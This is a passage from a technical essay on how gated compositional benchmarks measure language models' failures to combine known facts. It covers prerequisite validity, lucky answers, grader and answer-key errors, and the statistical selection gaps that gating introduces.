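The rise equals the share of questions removed times the difference in failure rate between the removed and the remaining questions. Even if the check removed 48% of a model's questions, a rise of 9.8 points would mean that the removed questions had a failure rate about 20 points higher than the rest. This gap would be expected if unstable facts caused some of the failures, but it could also occur if the removed questions were harder. The check removes questions whether or not the final answer was right, so the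 appendix's claim that all the removed questions would otherwise count as failures to combine is too strong.

Most of the failures remain whether the gate uses one check or two, so the choice matters less here than the size of the removed share suggests. It would matter more for a model that rarely fails, because a few percentage points could be most of its measured failure rate.

### Whether the sub-questions are really prerequisites

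Testing sub-questions reliably doesn't ensure that they are the right ones to test. A failure after the gate is a failure to combine only if the sub-questions are sufficient, meaning that together they cover everything the compound question requires except the combining. Each sub-question must also be necessary for answering the compound question, or failing it doesn't show that the model lacks something it needs.

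*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020), an early study of questions about images, examined both conditions. One main question was whether a banana was ripe enough to eat, and a sub-question was whether the bananas were mostly green or yellow. Crowdworkers wrote roughly three sub-questions for each main question. The study then sorted each pair of a main question and a sub-question into one of four outcomes, based on the answers of Pythia, a leading model of 2018.

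| Main question | Sub-question | Share of pairs | Interpretation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50.1% | Consistent with good reasoning |
| Right | Wrong | 19.7% | Failure of perception, and probably a shortcut or luck |
| Wrong | Right | 17.4% | Failure of reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.8% | Perception failed, so reasoning cannot be judged |

When the main answer was right, the sub-question was wrong 28% of the time. The model may have learned that the answer to such questions is usually yes. Or it may have judged the banana by its black spots, in which case the color was never a prerequisite. Selvaraju and colleagues also point out that a model might use the yellow color to judge ripeness and still fail to connect it with the word "yellow".

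Selvaraju and colleagues tested sufficiency by giving crowdworkers the sub-questions and their answers without the image. For 89% of the main questions, at least two out of three workers gave the right answer. With neither the image nor the sub-questions, the figure was 52%. This is a good test and would be cheap to run on other benchmarks. But it covers all of a question's sub-questions together, while the table counts each one separately. When the model gets the main question wrong and one sub-question right, it may have gotten another sub-question wrong, so the 17.4% probably includes some failures of perception. They did not test necessity, because workers would have had to think of every possible way to answer the main question.

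If a sub-question is a real prerequisite, a model that gets it wrong should do much worse on the compound question. Comparing accuracy in the two cases can therefore give a hint about necessity. Pythia got the compound question right in 74% of pairs where it answered the sub-question correctly and 61% of pairs where it got the sub-question wrong. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, so some of the 61% must be luck.

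The difference almost disappears in OracleLadder, where guessing is much harder. The table shows how often each of four models solved the whole problem without help at least once in eight tries.

| Model | Solved, when every step passed | Solved, when a step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70 of 306 (23%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 141 of 306 (46%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 38 of 268 (14%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |
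| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 108 of 264 (41%) | 35 of 90 (39%) |

DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 143 problems, and for 35 of them it had failed a supposed prerequisite in all eight tries. Either it solved those problems another way or the step tests were faulty. Faulty tests seem likely in many cases, because Wang and colleagues kept only problems whose steps the much weaker Qwen3-8B-Base could solve. A model may also lose credit for a correct step if it writes the answer in a form that the automatic grader cannot read. Failing a step test in all eight tries is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks something the problem requires.

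Some evaluations do not require a model to pass every prerequisite. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on 152,157 sub-questions, one for each part of a composed question. It compares the share of parts a model recognizes with the model's accuracy on the composed questions. A single badly chosen part has less influence on this comparison than it would in a gate, but the comparison does not show whether a model failed questions whose parts it had all recognized.

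### Prerequisites from a school curriculum

Sub-questions usually come from splitting a compound question, but Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) took their prerequisites from a curriculum in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* They used knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in the 1980s to describe what a student can know at a given time. In this theory, the set of concepts a student has mastered is a valid knowledge state only if it includes the prerequisites of every concept in the set. For example, a student who can solve quadratic equations should also be able to solve linear ones.

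The study used 4,118 math questions from the practice records of 18,066 students. GPT-4.1-mini labeled each question with concepts from New York State's school standards, which also specify each concept's prerequisites. Question A counts as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A is a prerequisite of some concept in B. By this definition, a question had 16.4 prerequisites on average.

Cui and colleagues then measured how often a learner who answered a question correctly had also answered every prerequisite correctly. In terms of the four cells from earlier, this is a / (a + c), the share of correct answers that would pass a gate.

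| Learner | Accuracy | Correct answers with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 72.7% |

They conclude that the models' knowledge is less coherent than the students', but the comparison may be unfair. The student records come from practice in which each student attempts only some of the questions. If the calculation for a student includes only the prerequisites they attempted, there are fewer chances to find a wrong answer.

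The students got at least one prerequisite wrong in 27% of the cases where they answered the main question correctly, so these prerequisites are not strict requirements. Cui and colleagues mention lucky guesses, careless slips and prerequisite questions that are harder than the question they are meant to support. Later versions of knowledge space theory include probabilities for guesses and slips, which a gate based on right and wrong answers leaves out.

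Labeling errors add to the problem. In a manual check of 400 questions, 317 (79.3%) had correct labels. On those 317, the share of successes with every prerequisite right rose to 55.7% for the best model and 81.6% for the students. Cui and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller number of prerequisites, 7.7 per question instead of 16.4. Fewer prerequisites should be easier to get all right, but the share fell for six of the eight models, so this cannot be the full explanation.

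The paper also reports that adding worked examples of prerequisite questions to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.5 for Qwen3-Next-80B, but lowered it by about 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Examples that tested the same skill or resembled the question helped more. The paper presents this as further evidence that the models do not organize knowledge as people do. A simpler explanation is that a capable model gains little from a reminder of easier math. The curriculum relation is useful for studying patterns of knowledge, but it would make a poor gate because a model can answer a question correctly without using the answer to any of its 16 supposed prerequisites.

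### Finer steps and missing steps

Even with well-chosen sub-questions, how often a model passes the gate depends on how finely someone divides the problem. If a model passes each step 94% of the time and the steps are independent, then for the same compound question it passes a two-step gate 88% of the time and a seven-step gate 65% of the time.

Wang and colleagues saw a much larger effect when a second model, Inkling, rewrote the steps for 39 problems. The average number of tested steps per problem rose from 2.2 to 7.0, and the number of problems in which gpt-oss-20b passed every step fell from 35 to 2. The new steps were also harder, with gpt-oss-20b solving 53% of them, compared with 94% of the original ones. If only the number of steps had changed, it should still have passed every step in about 26 problems, so the harder steps account for most of the drop.

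Changing the steps changed the diagnosis of many failures. For 11 of the 39 problems, gpt-oss-20b failed the whole problem with both versions of the steps, but OracleLadder classified these as failures to combine with the original steps and as a lack of capability with the new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing such labels only between sets of steps that are equally fine-grained. They also tried a looser gate that requires passing only half the steps. With the original steps, 38 problems passed this gate, compared with 25 with the new ones. The looser gate is less sensitive to the number of steps, but a model can pass it while lacking half of what it needs.

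Leaving out a step has the opposite effect. The model can pass every sub-question and still lack something the problem requires, and the gate then counts missing knowledge as a failure to combine the steps. OracleLadder examines 100 problems that one of its tested models could not solve even when given the steps and their answers. Two members of the research team labelled the problems, and 50 were classified as having an incomplete set of steps, meaning that the final answer did not follow from them. Both raters chose that label for 34 of the 50, and a tie-breaking rule assigned the other 16, so the exact number is debatable, but the problem is clearly common.

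Adding steps until nothing is missing does not fully solve this. The last step of a math problem often has the same answer as the problem itself, so a gate that included it would pass only models that could already solve the whole problem. Wang and colleagues therefore leave that step out of the test. When combining the sub-answers is itself difficult, evaluators must decide how much of that work to include in the sub-questions, and the conditional failure rate depends on their decision.

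The gate in *Composition Collapse* may also omit some prerequisites. Its 2,490 sub-questions equal exactly one for each fact counted in the questions' stated lengths. By the paper's description, however, a question about what followed a reference event also needs the date of that event, and an interval question needs two boundary dates. The paper's example of an interval question prints the boundary years, so a model would not need to recall them. Where a question does not print them, a model could pass the gate without knowing when the interval began or ended. Missing dates cannot explain the worst results, because Qwen3 failed most often on ranking questions, which need no extra dates.

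## Why the conditional failure rate is an upper bound, and when it is not

A model that passes a well-built gate can still get the compound question wrong for reasons other than an inability to combine the parts. It may format the right answer incorrectly, choose a distractor, decline to answer, or fail to recall a date that it recalled at the gate. The grader may also reject a correct answer. None of these is a *pure capability failure*, in which the model has every prerequisite but cannot solve the compound question under the stated test conditions.

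The conditional failure rate counts all these failures together. Call it R, and let κ be the share of the gate-passing set that consists of pure capability failures. Suppose the model also fails a share ε of the other gate-passing questions for unrelated reasons. Then

R = κ + ε(1 − κ).

The last term cannot be negative, so R is at least κ. This is why Yu and colleagues describe their residual failure rate as an upper bound on pure composition failure. The bound applies only to questions that pass the gate, and when few do, sampling error can put the measured rate below the true one.

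### Lucky answers can break the bound

The derivation assumes that every pure capability failure produces a wrong answer. A model that cannot compare two dates can still guess which event came first, though. Let γ be the share of pure capability failures on which the model gives the right answer anyway. The observed rate becomes

R = (1 − γ)κ + ε(1 − κ).

Suppose 100 questions pass the gate and the model cannot solve 40 of them. It gets 10 of those 40 right by luck (γ = 25%), which leaves 30 visible failures. It also fails 3 of the other 60 for unrelated reasons (ε = 5%). The observed failure rate is 33%, below the true rate of 40%.

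R is an upper bound only if unrelated failures are at least as common as lucky successes, that is, if ε(1 − κ) ≥ γκ, or equivalently κ ≤ ε / (γ + ε). In this example the limit is 5/30, or about 17%, so the bound fails for any model with a higher rate of pure capability failure. The bound is least reliable for the models that are worst at combining, because they have more failures that could become lucky successes.

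Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same limit for a language model that grades answers. Their example is a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a grader overstates a model's accuracy, and so understates its failure rate, whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

On the two-fact questions in *Composition Collapse*, lucky guesses could hide about half of a model's failures. DeepHermes failed 9 of the 19 questions that passed its gate, or 47%. If it guessed between the two events whenever it could not compare them, and had no unrelated failures, its true failure rate was about 95%. On the same assumptions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate would rise from 12% to 24%, and Qwen3's would stay at 0%. The real gap between DeepHermes and Qwen3 could therefore be about twice the reported 47 points.

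A model that declines to answer cannot succeed by luck. If two models each cannot solve 40% of the questions, and on those questions one guesses between two options while the other abstains, their observed failure rates are 20% and 40%. Qwen2.5 sometimes abstained, so doubling its observed failure rate may overestimate how often it cannot solve a question. Luck matters much less on ranking questions because a random order is rarely right.

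Lucky answers can come from shortcuts as well as from guessing. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a query asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer correctly without working out the year. They judged 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset to be open to such shortcuts.

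Yang and colleagues limited their dataset to queries whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, and excluded queries that a model might have answered from the wording alone. They measured how often models that knew both facts answered the two-step question correctly without writing out the intermediate answer. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when that answer was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Success rates were higher on a comparison dataset without these precautions, so ignoring shortcuts makes the conditional failure rate too low.

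A model can also reach the right answer by luck when it writes out its reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests stronger models on 32 math questions that a baseline model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The shares are probably far lower on ordinary questions, since these 32 were selected for unsound reasoning. Still, a correct final answer is weaker evidence of ability than the simple derivation assumes.

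### Correcting the rate

If γ and ε are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

κ = (R − ε) / (1 − γ − ε).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease, because tests miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Here, a pure capability failure corresponds to having the disease, and a wrong answer corresponds to testing positive. γ is the rate of missed cases, and ε is the rate of false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form for estimating a model's failure rate from an automated grader's verdicts.

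The table shows the true rates that are consistent with an observed rate of 33%.

| | No unrelated failures | ε = 5% | ε = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lucky successes | 33% | 29% | 21% |
| γ = 25% | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| γ = 50% | 66% | 62% | 51% |

We can therefore learn fairly little about κ from R alone, but R does rule out some combinations of error rates. If γ and ε add up to less than 100%, R must lie between ε and 1 − γ, apart from sampling error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

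In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave models a passage and asked which of two events in it happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small failed more than 85% of the time, almost always by naming the first event. Assuming that these models guessed at random would give a true failure rate of at least 170%, which is impossible, so they were not guessing at random. In one published example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly concluded that a blockade came before a treaty, then answered that the blockade happened second.

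The correction also adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. It lowers the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the estimated false-alarm rate, because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. An evaluator who estimates ε from a few dozen answers will also get an imprecise corrected rate.

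A more basic difficulty is that no reference test can establish that a model could not have combined two facts, whereas a blood test can establish who has HIV. Human graders can measure how often an automated grader makes mistakes, and the number of answer options gives a rough rate of correct guesses for some questions. Shortcuts and momentary distractions are much harder to measure, so it usually makes more sense to report a range of corrected rates than a single one.

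### An audit of 251 failures

Yu and colleagues tried to measure how much the conditional failure rate overstates the pure one. They used a partly rule-based procedure to assign a cause to each of 251 failures on questions that had passed both checks.

| Label | Failures |
|---|---|
| Confusion about the order of events or the limits of an interval | 88 |
| Scoring or format problem | 70 |
| Wrong type of answer | 31 |
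| Unnecessary abstention | 27 |
| Losing track of an intermediate result | 25 |
| Attaching a fact to the wrong event | 10 |

They treat the 70 scoring and format problems, or 28% of the failures, as artefacts and the other 181 as genuine failures to combine. In the main text, however, they attribute 14–21% of the failures to such problems, without showing how they get that range, although the count supports 28%.

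Some of the other labels are debatable too. A model that knows two dates and replies that it has insufficient evidence has failed to combine them, but it might have succeeded if the instructions had not offered that option. Abstention depends heavily on the prompt, as the previous section described. A model that gives the wrong type of answer may have misread the question. Without these two groups, 123 failures remain, or 49% of the total.

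All the audited failures come from two shorter side tests. One combined facts that three of the models reliably knew, and the other was a pilot that added scientific facts. The four models passed the gate on a total of 1,803 attempts in these tests, so the audited failures can also be given as rates.

| Failures counted | Number | Share of gate-passing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 251 | 13.9% |
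| Without scoring and format problems | 181 | 10.0% |
| Also without abstentions and wrong answer types | 123 | 6.8% |

Applying the 28% to the main benchmark would be a mistake, because the artefacts amount to only about 4% of the gate-passing attempts in the side tests. If they were equally common on the six-fact questions, where every model failed at least two thirds of the time, they would make up only a small share of the failures. Longer answers might produce more format problems, so the artefact rate could be higher there, but artefacts of this kind are very unlikely to explain most of the failures on long questions.

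The audit probably missed some faulty questions. Yu and colleagues print five examples of what they consider genuine failures, and three of them have problems. One asks what happened after Sputnik 1 (1957) but before the moon landing (1969). The model answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the only answer in the key is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Another asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and the answer in the key is the French Revolution, which came before both.

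In the remaining problem example, the question is what happened before the Panama Canal, "the California Gold Rush or the Louisiana Purchase". Both happened before the canal. If "before" applies to all three events, the model's answer, the American Revolutionary War, is correct. The original questions may have included answer options that the examples leave out, which would make some of the answer keys correct. But the examples appear to come from the pilot. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the pilot's facts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they contain some noise.

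The audit also examined only failures. It can lower the estimate of κ by showing that some failures were spurious, but it cannot raise the estimate by finding lucky successes. Finding those would require checking a sample of the correct answers as well, at least where the model wrote out its reasoning.

### How grading errors affect the gate and the outcome

A grader can make two kinds of mistakes, and the consequences depend on whether it is grading a sub-question or the compound question.

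| Mistake | On a sub-question | On the compound question |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a right answer | The question drops out although the model has the prerequisite | A success counts as a failure, so the rate rises |
| Accepts a wrong answer | The question stays in although the model lacks a prerequisite, so the rate probably rises | A failure counts as a success, so the rate falls |

As the previous section showed, a strict gate excludes many questions whose facts the model can recall, even when mistaken rejections are rare. These exclusions shrink the set of questions that pass, but do not necessarily bias the failure rate.

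For the 225 grading decisions that one author checked, which covered three models, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Grader accepted | Grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Author judged the answer right | 74 | 57 |
| Author judged the answer wrong | 9 | 85 |

The author agreed with 74 of the grader's 83 acceptances, a precision of 89%. The grader accepted 56% of the right answers, which is its recall. Yu and colleagues conclude that the grader is conservative and that the true failure rates are probably lower than reported.

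The error rates in this sample cannot hold for the whole benchmark. The grader accepted 87.7% of Qwen3's answers about single facts, so it cannot have wrongly rejected much more than 12% of them. It also accepted all 17 of Qwen3's answers to two-fact questions that passed the gate. Because the sample has many disputed cases, it is better evidence about the balance between the two kinds of mistakes than about how common they are.

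That balance supports the conclusion of Yu and colleagues as far as grading goes. The grader rejected 44% of right answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. At these rates, grading mistakes on the compound questions raise the measured failure rate unless the true rate is above 82%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, so it stays the same if both fall by the same factor. The argument does not cover a model that guesses the right event, because the grader is then correct to accept the answer.

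A bigger concern is that the grader accepted only 24% of Qwen2.5's correct answers, compared with 65% of Mistral's and 72% of DeepHermes's. The way the sample was drawn may explain some of this difference. If similar differences exist in the full benchmark, Qwen2.5's failure rate is inflated more than the other two models' rates, and applying the same correction to all three would not fix the comparison.

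The case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions. On biology questions graded by Mistral Large, 1 − γ − ε, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In the worst cases in the study, correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates reversed the sign of the difference in accuracy, with an apparently confident result. In simulations with a weak grader and a large difference in error rates between models, this shared correction did worse than no correction.

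People therefore need to grade a sample of each model's answers, including ones that the grader accepted. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, on a test where it accepts 30% of all answers. They calculate that estimating accuracy to within roughly 5 points either way takes about 200 hand-graded answers, even when the test is very large.

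### Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve

Even a perfect grader will mark a right answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 3% of the compound questions have a wrong key and a model always loses credit on them.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of measured failures that are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 49% |
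| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |

For a model that fails often, wrong answer keys cause only a small share of the measured failures. If 3% of the keys are wrong and the model's true failure rate is also 3%, they cause about half. The conditional failure rate is then still an upper bound, but a loose one, and improving the model further hardly lowers it.

A gate removes some questions with wrong answer keys, but not all of them. If a question set has the wrong date for the telephone, the key to the sub-question is also wrong, so a model that knows the right date fails the gate and the question drops out. The gate cannot catch a mistake in the key's last step, such as a wrong ranking of correct dates or an interval that contains two of the listed events. Because the gate also removes many failures caused by missing knowledge, the remaining wrong keys can account for a larger share of the failures that are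 left.

*Composition Collapse* may have some questions of this kind. In the paper's example of an interval question, only one of the four events is supposed to fall between 1918 and 1969, but both the Cuban Missile Crisis and the discovery of penicillin do. The example may have been written only for the paper, but the 180 interval questions are worth checking for the same flaw.

Studies of ungated benchmarks suggest that 3% is not a pessimistic assumption. Vendrow and colleagues took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one of several leading models missed. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they removed 26 of 300 questions as badly written and corrected one answer key. About 48% of the models' errors on the original sample came from these faults. For HotpotQA, whose questions need two facts, the share was 91%.

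Faulty questions can also distort rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing them from GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models listed.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to find the cause of 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. Most of these were answers by GPT-5.6-Sol.

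| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a right answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same value as √6P/18. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47% to 79% after experts removed faulty questions and regraded the rest. The two percentages cover different sets of questions, but the experts found only 8 genuine errors among the 98 they examined in the physics portion.

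So for a strong model, an unaudited conditional failure rate may mostly measure the quality of the benchmark. This audit, like the one by Yu and colleagues, concentrated on rejected answers, so it provides little evidence about wrong answers that the graders accepted.

Evaluators do not have to check every question by hand. Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to flag suspicious questions, such as those that better models tend to miss. In their reviews, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to review answer keys without showing it the models' answers. Every model missed 94 of the questions with at least eight choosing the same wrong option. The review, which included a second pass instructed to defend the published key, found a fault in 59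 of these. Checking for such agreement is an easy way to spot a possible bad key, though models can also share a misconception.

### Failures that longer reasoning repairs

Even with perfect grading and correct keys, κ depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. Yu and colleagues normally limited models to one to four sentences of reasoning. When they let Qwen3 think at length, it solved many of the questions it had failed.

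| Question length | Earlier failures solved |
|---|---|
| 4 facts | 13 of 18 |
| 6 facts | 7 of 10 |
| 8 facts | 3 of 4 |

The counts of 18 and 4 cover only some of the original failures, since Qwen3 failed about 25 four-fact questions and 12 eight-fact ones in the standard run. They are probably the failures on questions that passed the gate in both runs, because thinking also changed some of Qwen3's answers about single facts. Three out of four is very little evidence by itself, but the overall failure rates also fell a great deal at these lengths, as the previous section described.

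Yu and colleagues take the result to mean that much of the measured failure comes from too little computation while the model writes its answer, rather than from a permanent inability to combine facts. The repaired failures can still count as capability failures, because a pure capability failure is defined relative to the test conditions. For example, a model that cannot rank four events within four sentences lacks the ability under that limit, even if it succeeds with more space. This matters to someone who runs the model with a short reasoning budget to save time or money.

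The same failures are poor evidence that the model cannot combine facts at all. The relevant bound for that claim is the much lower failure rate with long reasoning. Yang and colleagues forbid written intermediate steps to test what models can do without them, and they find that the same models do much better when allowed to reason in writing. Both kinds of measurement are legitimate if the conclusion states the conditions.

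Some repairs may not be due to the extra reasoning. If answers are unstable, rerunning the failures will fix some of them anyway, and Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's answers often changed with the prompt format. A fair test would rerun the failures with the same reasoning limit but different wording, and also count how many earlier successes became failures. The fall in Qwen3's overall failure rate is more convincing than the number of repairs because it includes changes in both directions.

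Ranking had been Qwen3's worst task on four-fact questions, but with long reasoning it failed 4% of ranking questions across all lengths. Sorting a list plausibly needs space to write, which would explain the large improvement. On questions about which event followed a reference event, Qwen3 still failed 53% of the time with long reasoning.

It is less clear why a model that can rank eight events fails half the time at finding the ones after a given date. The gate may not have checked whether the model knew the date of the reference event. The questions may also have more than one right answer. The paper's example asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press did. It would be sensible to read the questions before treating these failures as a limit of the model.

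The physics audit includes a more convincing capability failure. One problem asked for the sum of three symmetry factors (whole numbers that belong to diagrams in quantum field theory). In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, instead of the factors themselves. It had a high reasoning setting and access to tools, and the experts had confirmed that the question and its answer key were sound.

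## How the gate changes which questions are counted

A gate tends to keep the questions that a model finds easier. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard compound questions, and a model passes the gate on all the easy ones but only 20% of the hard ones. When it has every prerequisite, it fails to combine them on 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Assume it always gets a question wrong when it lacks a prerequisite, and that it makes no other mistakes.

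| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Pass the gate | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Pass the gate, but whole wrong | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Whole wrong, with or without the gate passed | 5 | 46 | 51 |
| Whole wrong if the model receives every prerequisite | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The ungated failure rate is 51%, and the conditional failure rate is 11 out of 60, or 18%. The model would fail 35% of the questions if an evaluator gave it all the prerequisites. The 18% is correct for the 60 questions that pass the gate, but it is about half the 35% rate of combination failure on the whole benchmark, because hard questions make up half of the benchmark and only a sixth of the gate-passing set. The conditional failure rate is therefore not an upper bound on combination failure across all 100 questions, even with perfect grading and no lucky answers.

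The 51% failure rate is too high because it includes failures caused by missing knowledge. Of the 40 hard questions that fail the gate, the model could solve 16 if it had the prerequisites, but it would still fail the other 24. The gate is meant to exclude only the 16, but it excludes all 40.

The 35% cannot be calculated from the gated results alone, because nobody has observed the model trying to combine the prerequisites of those 40 questions. The failure rate for the whole benchmark would be 11% if the model could always combine them and 51% if it never could. In general, if P is the gate pass rate and R is the conditional failure rate, the failure rate for the whole benchmark lies between P × R and P × R + (1 − P).

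The conditional failure rate can also rise when a model improves. If this model learned the prerequisites of every hard question and combined them no better than before, its ungated failure rate would fall from 51% to 35%, but its conditional failure rate would rise from 18% to 35%.

### The size and direction of the selection gap

The *selection gap* is the rate on the gate-passing set minus the same rate on all questions. Let C be 1 if a question passes the gate and 0 if it does not, and let A be 1 if the measured outcome occurs, such as a wrong answer. The rate on all questions is E[A], the average of A. The rate on the gate-passing set is E[AC] / P(C=1), the share of questions that pass and have the outcome, divided by the share that pass. The difference is

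E[AC] / P(C=1) − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] P(C=1)) / P(C=1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C=1).

The last step is just the definition of covariance, so the formula holds whatever causes a question to pass or fail.

In the example, 60% of all questions pass the gate, 11% pass and show a failure to combine, and 35% would show one with the prerequisites supplied. The covariance is 0.11 − 0.35 × 0.60 = −0.10. Dividing by 0.60 gives a selection gap of −16.7 percentage points, the difference between 18.3% among questions that pass and 35% among all questions. If A is instead any wrong answer in the ordinary test, the covariance is 0.11 − 0.51 × 0.60 = −0.196, and the gap is −32.7 points. The additional 16 points come from missing knowledge.

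The gap also equals the share of questions excluded (1 − P) times the difference in failure rate between the questions that pass and those that do not. It is negative when the questions that pass have a lower failure rate, positive when they have a higher one, and zero when the rates are equal or every question passes. Its size cannot exceed 1 − P.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces a version of the formula to 1954 and applies it to any sample selected from a population. He rewrites the gap as the product of the correlation between selection and outcome, the standard deviation of the outcome, and √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share selected. The last factor is about 0.8 for a gate that passes 60% of questions and 3 for one that passes 10%, so if the correlation and standard deviation stay the same, the stricter gate produces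 almost four times the gap.

Adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce any of the three factors. Meng illustrates this with surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. He estimates a correlation of only −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400.

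The conditional and ungated failure rates differ fairly little in the benchmarks that earlier sections covered in enough detail to compare them. In AgentCoMa, the conditional failure rate was about 45% and the ungated rate 49%, a gap of about −4 points. In OracleLadder, Wang and colleagues' counts give gaps between −1.4 and +0.5 points for the four models discussed earlier, because passing the step tests hardly predicted success on the whole problem. These gaps are weak evidence of how often the models would fail to combine the steps they had missed.

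A benchmark could also have a large positive gap. If it used obscure events only in simple two-way comparisons and famous events in long rankings, the gate would mostly keep the rankings. The conditional failure rate would then overstate how often the model fails to combine facts across the whole benchmark.

### Shared difficulty and collider bias

In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, difficulty explains the whole selection gap for combination failure. Hard questions pass the gate less often and have a higher rate of combination failure, but among hard questions that rate is the same whether or not they pass. Reweighting therefore easily corrects the gap. Only one in five hard questions passes, so each one that passes should count five times. The reweighted rate is (5 + 6 × 5) / (50 + 10 × 5), or 35%.

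The correction works only if some questions of every difficulty pass and if passing is unrelated to the outcome among equally difficult questions. An evaluator can check the first condition by counting the questions that pass at each difficulty level. The second is much harder to check because the outcomes for the excluded questions are missing.

Selection can also create misleading patterns among equally difficult questions. A *collider* is something with two separate causes, and looking only at cases where it occurred can make those causes correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Ear infections and throat infections may be independent in the population, but a clinic patient without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since something must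 have brought the patient there.

A model can likewise pass a gate because it understands the prerequisites or because it has memorized phrases that give the right sub-answers. Suppose each is true for half the questions, independently of the other.

| | Understands | Does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Has memorized the answers | 25 pass | 25 pass |
| Has not memorized them | 25 pass | 25 fail |

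Across all 100 questions, the model understands half of those it has memorized and half of those it has not. Among the 75 that pass the gate, it understands half of the memorized questions and all of the others. Someone who studied only these 75 could conclude that memorizing answers hinders understanding. Reweighting by difficulty would not help, because all the questions are equally hard. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that ignoring a confounder (a common cause, such as difficulty) can bias a result, and so can conditioning on a collider.

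The link between the two causes is separate from the selection gap. If this model can combine facts only when it understands them, it fails 50% of all questions and 33% of those that pass the gate. The rates differ because understanding helps with both the gate and the compound question. Without memorized answers, only the 50 questions the model understands would pass the gate, and it would fail none of them, so the gap would be larger. Memorization narrows the gap by letting through some questions the model doesn't understand.

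### A measured gap on arithmetic problems

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, directly measured a selection gap in evaluations of faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Some faithfulness studies count only cases where the final answer was right. This gate depends on the answer to the whole problem rather than on sub-questions, but the covariance formula still applies because C can be any condition that a case either meets or fails.

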